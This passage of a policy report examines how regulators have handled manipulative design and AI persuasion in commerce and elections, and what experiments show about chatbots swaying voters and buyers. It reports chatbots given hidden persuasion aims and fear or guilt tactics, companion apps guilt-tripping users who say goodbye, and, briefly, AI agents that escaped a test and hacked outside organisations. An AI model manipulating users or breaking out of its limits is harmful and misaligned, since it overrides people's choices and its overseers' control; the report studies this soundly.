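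The AI Act's requirement of significant harm makes its ban on manipulative AI hard to use against political campaigns, but would also help the ban survive a free-speech challenge. If an authority treated every distorted vote as significant harm, it would have to persuade a court that it was not just policing political argument. It would also need better evidence than the Romanian judges had, and would have to let the campaign contest that evidence.

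## What regulators have enforced in sales and in campaigns

Regulators have won large sums from companies that tricked customers into paying. In politics, the penalties are usually smaller. Most political cases have depended on payments, personal data, phone lines or platforms' duties, and regulators rarely had to show that anyone had manipulated a voter. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine or formal investigation under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation.

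### Amazon's subscription screens

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over how it sold Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and video streaming. The FTC accused the company of using confusing screens to enrol millions of people without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. Shoppers who wanted to decline had to press a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". According to the agency's complaint, cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, and Amazon had named the process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

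Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million customers, an average of roughly $43 each. It must now show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. WTTW News' *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations* reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing and that its subscriptions brought in more than $12 billion in a single quarter, which makes the settlement equal to about 19 days of subscription revenue.

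The FTC sued under section 5 of the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. ROSCA requires online sellers to disclose the main terms before they take payment details, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA was important because the FTC can seek civil penalties for breaching it, but generally not for a first breach of section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds in section 5 cases. A lender that used a chatbot to exploit people's fears, but took no recurring charge, might at first face only an order to stop.

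The evidence against Amazon was unusually strong. In documents the FTC obtained before the trial, Amazon staff called selling subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and described unwanted sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer". On 17 September the court denied Amazon's request for judgment without a trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The judge also ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Fortune (2025) reports that the company settled days into the jury trial. An agency might find no such messages at a lender whose chatbot learned its sales tricks in training.

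FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that Amazon had designed its "subscription traps" to manipulate consumers. But the agency did not need to prove manipulation. It could compare Amazon's screens with the law's requirements on disclosure, consent and cancellation. In *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau again cited the Amazon case and ROSCA in describing the agency's work (Mufarrige, 2026).

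An earlier and much smaller case came closer to automated persuasion. NGL, an app popular with teenagers, let people receive anonymous messages from friends. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney accused the company of sending users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then selling a subscription that promised to reveal who had written them. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The scheme exploited teenagers' curiosity and insecurity, but the case was simple because no friend had written the messages. A companion chatbot that openly acted hurt to sell a subscription would be harder to prosecute.

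### American action on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they handle the risks of companion chatbots, especially for children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). They must answer, but the FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

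The FTC resolution behind the inquiry covers how the companies develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users about risks. A regulator would need much the same information to judge whether a companion app was manipulating its users. No publicly known enforcement case has come out of the inquiry so far.

In January 2025 the agency had already referred a complaint to the Department of Justice about My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app, alleging that it posed risks to young users. Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the complaint misapplied section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman a few days later, and no lawsuit is known to have followed. His objection shows that free speech can be an obstacle to regulating chatbots even when the provider is an ordinary business and the conversation isn't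 about an election.

States and families have gone further by suing companion companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its companion app was for children. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against such companies. Advocacy groups, not the agency, wrote the 67-page "FTC complaint" that the report also mentions. They filed it with the FTC, asking it to act against Replika, a companion app whose marketing they considered deceptive.

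### European cases against chatbot providers

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It had blocked the app in Italy two years earlier, partly out of concern that a chatbot designed to affect users' moods could endanger children and emotionally fragile people. But it fined Luka for breaking the GDPR rather than for that danger. Luka had handled personal data without a proper legal basis, explained this poorly to users and failed to check their ages. The authority could not have used these grounds against a chatbot that followed data protection law while pressing a lonely user to buy an upgrade.

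In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case around the end of the year without a fine, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The authority could treat inadequate warnings as an unfair commercial practice because people need to know about a product's faults when they decide whether to use it.

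In 2024, after Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the deadline for getting new candidates onto the ballot had passed in several states. Five state election officials wrote to Elon Musk, who owns X, and the company changed Grok so that it sent people with questions about voting to an official website. This was a quick and sensible outcome, but the officials got it by asking. Unlike the Italian authority, they had no power to make the company's promise binding.

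A Dutch regulator also had to rely on publicity. Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice, giving them profiles of voters who supported various parties. More than half the time, the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, often regardless of the profile. There was no sign that any company had intended this slant. The authority warned voters not to rely on the chatbots and urged providers to stop them from giving voting advice, but announced no fines.

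The European Commission opened its own investigation in January 2026 into X's use of Grok. That case is mainly about sexualised deepfakes, so it is unlikely to settle how far a chatbot may go in persuading people.

### X's paid checkmark

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. Blue checkmarks had once shown that the company, then called Twitter, had confirmed the identity of a well-known person or organisation, but X began selling them to anyone. The Commission objected that X called these accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). This exposed users to scams and impersonation, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026).

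EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the €120 million fine to the checkmark's deceptive design (under Article 25), €35 million to a poor archive of advertisements, and €40 million to the obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the checkmark, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

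This is the closest any regulator has come to enforcing one rule on deceptive design in both commerce and politics. A bought checkmark could make a fake lender or a fake candidate look genuine. The Commission did not have to distinguish between the two, or to identify anyone who had lost money or voted differently. But its finding was about a false signal that the platform itself displayed. Article 25 would not stop an accurately labelled account from using a chatbot to frighten people into borrowing or voting.

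The penalty for the advertising archive may prove just as useful in elections. The study that counted undeclared political advertisements in Cyprus relied on such archives, and without them it could not have shown how badly Meta and TikTok were applying their own bans.

### Voters' data and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of alleged political manipulation ended with a finding about a broken promise to people who took a personality test. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked with a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, whose Facebook app offered the test. The app included a promise not to collect users' names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which identify them, and data about their friends. About 270,000 people used the app, which gathered data from the profiles of tens of millions. Cambridge Analytica used the data to score American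 voters on personality traits and match them to voter records.

In December 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had violated section 5 of the FTC Act by deceiving consumers about the data it collected and by falsely claiming to take part in the Privacy Shield, an agreement on transfers of data from Europe. The FTC banned further misrepresentations and ordered the firm, which was already bankrupt, to delete the data, but did not fine it.

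The FTC did not find that the adverts had manipulated voters. It found that the firm had deceived the app's users, but they were not the main targets of the adverts, since most of the voters the firm profiled had never used the app or read its promise. The FTC would have had no case if the firm had told the truth about the data and then written the same adverts.

Facebook received by far the largest penalty linked to the scandal, agreeing in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order on privacy. It also paid $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors about the misuse of users' data. Federal regulators therefore penalized Facebook for what it had told its users and shareholders, while the voters who saw the adverts had no claim of their own as voters. It isn't clear that the adverts worked. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),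 which investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly common ones and that some of its own staff had doubted them.

Leave.EU, which had campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, sent its subscribers more than a million political emails that also advertised insurance from a company owned by its main donor, Arron Banks. It also sent a political newsletter to the insurer's customers. In 2019 the ICO fined the campaign and the insurer a total of £120,000 under the rules on electronic marketing, because the recipients had not properly consented. Under those rules, both political appeals and sales pitches can count as marketing, so the ICO could act against both practices without deciding whether the emails were true, fair or manipulative.

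Data protection law applies even to government institutions. In 2023 the European Commission ran adverts on X in the Netherlands to build support for a disputed law on detecting child abuse material. The campaign excluded users who seemed interested in topics such as Brexit or certain right-wing politicians. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, ruled that the Commission had unlawfully processed data about people's political opinions. The Supervisor reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it.

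### Pre-ticked donation boxes

American political campaigns have used some of the same payment screens as online shops. In 2020 Donald Trump's campaign raised money through WinRed, a Republican donation platform, on pages with a pre-ticked box that made a donation recurring. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the campaign and its partner committees had refunded about $122 million of their 2020 donations, or 10.7% of what they had raised through WinRed. Joe Biden's campaign, which used the Democratic platform ActBlue, refunded 2.2%. Some refunds had other causes, such as gifts above the legal limit.

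Four state attorneys general, including Minnesota's Keith Ellison, asked WinRed for information under their consumer protection laws. WinRed sued to stop them, arguing that federal campaign finance law bars states from regulating how a federal political committee raises money. In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument as it applied to Minnesota. Federal election law overrides state rules on subjects such as contribution limits and disclosure, but the judges concluded that it does not override a general law against deceiving people. The court did not consider the claims against the other three states because it found that Minnesota was the wrong place to bring them.

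The ruling let the inquiry continue without deciding whether WinRed had deceived anyone, and no penalty is known to have followed. Still, if the campaign chatbot steered a supporter into monthly payments, federal election law would probably not protect the campaign from a state's consumer investigators under the ruling, at least in the states the Eighth Circuit covers.

Federal law gives shoppers a specific protection against unwanted recurring charges that donors lack. ROSCA applies to goods and services sold online, so it was available against Amazon over unwanted Prime subscriptions, but it does not fit political donations. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission unanimously asked Congress to ban pre-ticked boxes for repeated donations, having concluded that its existing powers did not let it do so. A donor with an unwanted weekly payment therefore depended on a refund from the campaign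 or help from a state.

### The AI-voiced Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their votes for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. Kramer was working for one of Biden's rivals, Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied knowing about the call. Kramer later said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

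The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display a false number with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. The calls had appeared to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Misleading voters was part of the harm that the FCC attributed to Kramer, so this case comes nearer than most to punishing manipulation. But the FCC would have needed another law if Kramer had shown his own number, because the act only covers false ones.

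Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. It had vouched for the number with the highest level of confidence without properly checking whether the caller had a right to use it. Lingo had no part in writing the message, and the FCC did not need to show that Lingo knew what the message said.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer under election law with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. The defence argued that the primary was little more than a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate because supporters had to write in his name. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked. Even with a cloned voice, a named culprit and a false statement about voting, prosecutors may not win a conviction. Kramer reportedly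 said that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

Prosecutors also ultimately lost their case against Douglass Mackey, who posted images before the 2016 election that invited Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message, which was impossible. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because the government had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The judges did not need to decide whether the images had deceived anyone.

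#### An older robocall that ended differently

Courts have sometimes punished people for their effect on voters, including in a case from before voice cloning became widespread. In the summer of 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative activists, arranged about 85,000 calls, many of them to Black neighbourhoods. The recording warned that voting by post would put people's details in a database that police would use to pursue old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts.

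In March 2023 a federal judge in New York held the two men liable under the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and other civil rights laws. That act forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or trying to, so the voters who sued did not have to show that the calls had stopped anyone from voting. The men agreed in 2024 to pay up to $1.25 million.

This judgment is the best precedent for acting against a campaign chatbot that exploits money worries. The recording used fear of debt collectors, much as the chatbot in the opening example uses worry about overdue rent. However, the calls made a false threat to stop people from voting, while the chatbot uses a real worry to win a vote. Campaigns ordinarily use real worries to win votes too, though less precisely.

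The FCC separately fined Wohl, Burkman and Burkman's firm $5.1 million for making 1,141 calls in the same campaign to mobile phones without the owners' consent, at $4,500 a call. The fine was about four times the most the men agreed to pay for intimidating voters across the whole campaign.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to address the risks from political adverts, paid political content and coordinated fake activity that could exploit its recommendation system.

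The Commission can decide the case on TikTok's own risk assessments and on what the company did about the risks it found. It does not have to establish how many people changed their votes, or even who organised the campaign for Călin Georgescu, so it avoids the problem of proof in the Romanian judgment. If TikTok broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but this law sets no penalty for the campaign's organisers.

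After two years, the Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision. A separate case about TikTok's advertising archive ended in December 2025, when the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company. That case may have moved faster partly because it is easier to establish whether an archive works than whether a company took adequate precautions against an organised campaign.

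The same duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the EU added to its list of very large services under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). Services have four months to comply, so from the end of December OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT could affect elections, and the Commission will be able to investigate if OpenAI does this badly. These duties will still not apply to a small campaign's own chatbot.

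### How far the pattern holds

Most of the political cases began with alarm about manipulation, but the authorities acted on something easier to establish.

| Case | Cause of the alarm | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Adverts matched to voters' personalities | A false promise about personal data | An order, with no fine |
| Leave.EU and its partner insurer | Mixing politics and sales | Marketing emails without consent | £120,000 in fines |
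| WinRed | Supporters making repeat donations unawares | State consumer protection law | The inquiry could continue in Minnesota |
| Wohl and Burkman | Frightening Black voters away from postal voting | Voter intimidation; calls without consent | Up to $1.25 million; a $5.1 million fine |
| The Biden robocall | A cloned voice discouraging people from voting | A false caller number; failure to check it | Fines and settlements of $7 million, but an acquittal |
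| TikTok in Romania | A hidden campaign for one candidate | A platform's duty to reduce election risks | Still open |

The judgment against Wohl and Burkman is an exception, and the FCC's fine against Kramer is a partial one. Both involved attempts to keep people from voting. None of these cases punished anyone for manipulating people into preferring one candidate to another.

Regulators can also enforce outright bans on certain content, where they exist. South Korea's election commission had hundreds of deepfake posts removed before the 2024 parliamentary election under the country's ban on realistic AI-made campaign material. Here too, officials did not have to find that the posts were manipulative.

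The commercial cases are more like the political ones than they first appear. Amazon's settlement was about terms, consent and cancellation, Replika's fine was about data, and DeepSeek's commitments were about warnings. No regulator in these cases had to decide whether pressure alone had weakened a customer's ability to choose. Commerce does have a larger number of specific duties, many of which target the usual results of manipulation, such as an unwanted charge. Most of the duties in politics apply to the money, data or equipment behind a message.

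The cases also differ in who gets compensated. Amazon's customers will receive $1.5 billion because each unwanted charge was for a specific amount. In the Biden case, the FCC's penalties go to the government. The League of Women Voters and several New Hampshire voters also sued Kramer, and reportedly won a modest default judgment after he failed to defend himself. Such a judgment does little to test the legal arguments. The people who sued had also received an illegal call, whereas a voter who had only read a persuasive text would have no obvious sum to claim.

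These cases are a poor guide to how often manipulation happens, because agencies choose cases they can win and may avoid political ones for fear of seeming partisan. The cases do show that the lender in the opening example would risk enforcement if its chatbot hid a recurring charge. The campaign would risk it if its chatbot hid a recurring donation, phoned people in a cloned voice without consent, or used their data unlawfully. Regulators have not yet punished anything like a campaign chatbot that stays on the campaign's own website and uses a voter's fears to win their vote.

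### The record of Article 5(1)(a)

National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European Commission's AI Office gained its own enforcement powers a year later. Neither is publicly known to have fined or formally investigated anyone for harmful manipulation.

The closest activity has been in Denmark, where the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The inspections covered industries including telemarketing, where an AI system that pressed customers to buy could well fall under Article 5(1)(a). But the agency also enforces several other bans, as its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel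 5* explains. One forbids most emotion recognition at work, an obvious concern in call centres that monitor their staff, so the choice of industry does not prove that the agency was looking for manipulation.

The AI Office's first inquiries under the act concern hacking. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office's requests for information cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These requests relate to the duties on general-purpose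 models. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption excludes such tests.

It is too early to read much into the lack of manipulation cases. Many countries set up their authorities late, and an authority can look into a complaint without announcing it. The X decision took almost two years from the opening of formal proceedings, under a law that does not require significant harm. The AI Office is also planning for long investigations. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the draft is adopted, a company that breaks the rules in 2026 could still be fined in the mid-2030s.

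## Experiments and field observations on AI persuasion

An authority that wants to bring the first manipulation case under the AI Act will need evidence that a chatbot's technique changes what people decide. Experiments provide some of this evidence, showing that chatbots can shift political opinions by several percentage points and purchases by much more. But the political effects seem to come mainly from making many factual claims, which the law mostly treats as legitimate. When campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026, only a small share replied.

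### How far chatbots move voters

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots in three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It had instructions to be respectful and factual, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

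A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the larger effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. In 2025, similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

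A four-point shift on a scale of support may reflect many people becoming slightly more favorable to a candidate they still opposed, rather than four voters in a hundred switching sides. The AI Act's test of material distortion requires a changed decision, so these results are only indirect evidence of such distortion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied policy issues instead of candidates. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Ordinary commercial models typically shifted opinions by around 10 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of its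 effect remained a month later.

How long persuasion lasts matters more in politics than in sales. A loan chatbot needs to influence the borrower only until the borrower signs, but a campaign chatbot's influence has to last until the person votes, despite what the other side says in the meantime.

### Information, accuracy and tailoring

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective approach in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than two methods borrowed from psychology and canvassing, which were reframing an issue in the listener's moral terms and asking people about their own experiences. Lin and colleagues likewise found that their chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

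Giving people relevant information is part of what the European Commission means by lawful persuasion, but the information also has to be accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

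The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). According to Waldron, Rand's explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

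This makes the AI Act harder for an authority to enforce, because the Act requires that the technique caused the changed decision. Proof that a chatbot made many false claims and changed many minds would not show that the false claims changed those minds. The fabrication test is weak evidence either way, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

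A rule on accuracy would also affect the parties unequally. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be factual. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Any regulator that enforced such a rule would face accusations of bias, even if it checked every claim the same way.

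#### Tailoring to the individual

EU law restricts the personal data a campaign can use for targeting, on the theory that tailored messages are more dangerous. There is little evidence that tailoring has a large effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving models information about the user's views and background added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for interactive messages conflicts with the advantage that GPT-4o showed in conversation.

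*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported more positive results. It tested political appeals as well as iPhone adverts written for more or less extraverted people. Participants rated AI-written political appeals as more persuasive when the appeals matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more to the politician who used them, about $2 out of $100 for a typical difference in ideology. But people's ratings of a message are weaker evidence than a measured change in their beliefs.

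None of these experiments tested a message like the line about overdue rent. The models in the British study received people's opinions and facts such as age, gender and party, but not their debts or fears. Even the chatbots without this information could respond to whatever people typed, so the comparison probably understates how much tailoring adds to a conversation. Still, the results suggest that limits on data would leave most of a campaign chatbot's influence intact.

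#### Small models

Training a model to persuade matters more than its size. The British researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A campaign or lender could run a model of that size on a laptop.

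In a study that ended in May 2025, multiplying a model's computing power by ten added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the study's figures may be too low for the chatbots that campaigns and lenders can use now.

### Steering purchases

Commercial experiments can observe an actual choice, which political ones usually cannot. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book study, a chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose sponsored titles. That choice is much closer to a transactional decision than a score on an opinion scale is to a vote. However, the stakes were low, and someone with no strong preference between two novels may be easier to steer than someone deciding whether to borrow money.

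*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed purchasing decisions and emotional problems with an AI agent. In the purchasing tasks, 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3% of those whose agent had a hidden aim of promoting that option. A third agent, which had the same hidden aim plus a set of explicit psychological tactics, was no more effective, at 59.6%. The sample was small and the purchases were hypothetical, but the hidden aim seems to have mattered more than the tactics, which supports rules about concealed incentives.

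People may not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers even when a disclosure is available. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. They also tended not to click on the disclosure.

#### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

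In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,200 real farewells on six of the most popular companion apps. In 37% of cases, the app answered the goodbye with one of six emotional pressure tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

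The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Compared with an ordinary farewell, the manipulative ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This figure is so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell did very little afterwards. Those who stayed were driven by curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to call the app manipulative and to say they would leave it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

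This is good evidence for a consumer authority because it measures how often real products use a tactic and tests the tactic's effect. However, the experiments measured continued use, not spending, although the proposed Digital Fairness Act would treat continued use as a transactional decision. They also did not test a companion that asked its user to take out a loan or vote for someone, and a brief chat in an experiment cannot reproduce months of attachment.

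### One model in finance and politics

Akbulut and colleagues come closest to testing both of this report's chatbots. Their nine experiments tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

In the finance task, people divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then talked to a chatbot that secretly favoured one fund, and divided the money again. Finally, they could stake a real-seeming bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. In the policy task, the chatbot argued for or against a national policy. People could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a chatbot, so the results measure what conversation adds to a biased selection of facts.

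Some chatbots had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Others had the same covert goal but were told not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, the first group of chatbots used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet people were not significantly more likely to change their views on policy or sign the petition with one group than with the other. Both groups of chatbots were more persuasive than the cards. In the finance conversations, the instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but not to reverse one or to stake more often.

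People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations. A chatbot may appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The chatbot's effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, with policy in between. This does not show that investors are easier to manipulate than voters, because the cards were unusually persuasive in the health task, and the researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of investing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. An authority therefore could not safely use a trial on American investors as evidence about German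 voters.

Because manipulative tactics and actual influence do not reliably occur together, a rule that bans listed tactics would cover some chatbots that influence nobody and miss others that influence people without those tactics. A rule based on effects would also cover some honest persuasion. The AI Act requires both a manipulative tactic and an effect, so it avoids covering ineffective chatbots or honest persuasion, but the authority must prove both elements.

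### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not stop it from persuading them. Participants in both large political studies knew they were talking to one. Waldron describes a third study, in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert was writing. The persuasion seems to come mostly from the arguments themselves, so the AI Act's duty to identify a chatbot as AI probably leaves much of the chatbot's influence in place.

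Disclosure changes how people judge the sender. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to evaluate an approach from a campaign, made by either a human or a chatbot and intended either to inform or to persuade. People in both countries found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Openly persuasive approaches drew similarly negative reactions. But the study did not find that people were consistently less willing to take part in the conversation when a chatbot approached them.

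Nobody in that study talked to a chatbot, so it cannot show whether disapproval makes people harder to persuade. It does suggest that campaigns might avoid disclosure unless the law requires it, because they would lose trust even if few people ended the conversation.

More specific disclosure may work better. Smith and colleagues built an interface that exposed a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, and it removed most of the chatbot's influence. However, a lender or campaign would have little reason to build one for itself.

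### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Several companies sold American campaigns chatbots that text voters. One, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that Convos had reached about half that number by July. The company's models learn from material such as the candidate's website (Deseret News, 2026). A human usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

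The best figures for a single race come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if the chatbot changed a tenth of their votes, which is a generous assumption, that would be about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, but the figures cannot show whether the chatbot helped, because those who replied may already have favoured her.

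Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is again about 1% of texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond. Both figures can be correct if each person received several texts. Of those who responded, 10–20% exchanged ten or more messages, and some talked to the chatbot for hours. These long conversations are much closer to the laboratory studies than the average campaign text is, but they are rare.

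These numbers support the doubts of Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher who told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments. The British participants were paid to take part, and campaigns cannot count on that sort of attention. The field experiment also supports his doubts, since eight weeks of stealth persuasion had little effect on political views.

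AI campaign texts could still reach more voters, because they cost little and more campaigns are trying them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to make voters feel that someone was listening. The chatbots also collect information about what each voter wants, and campaigns use it to shape later messages.

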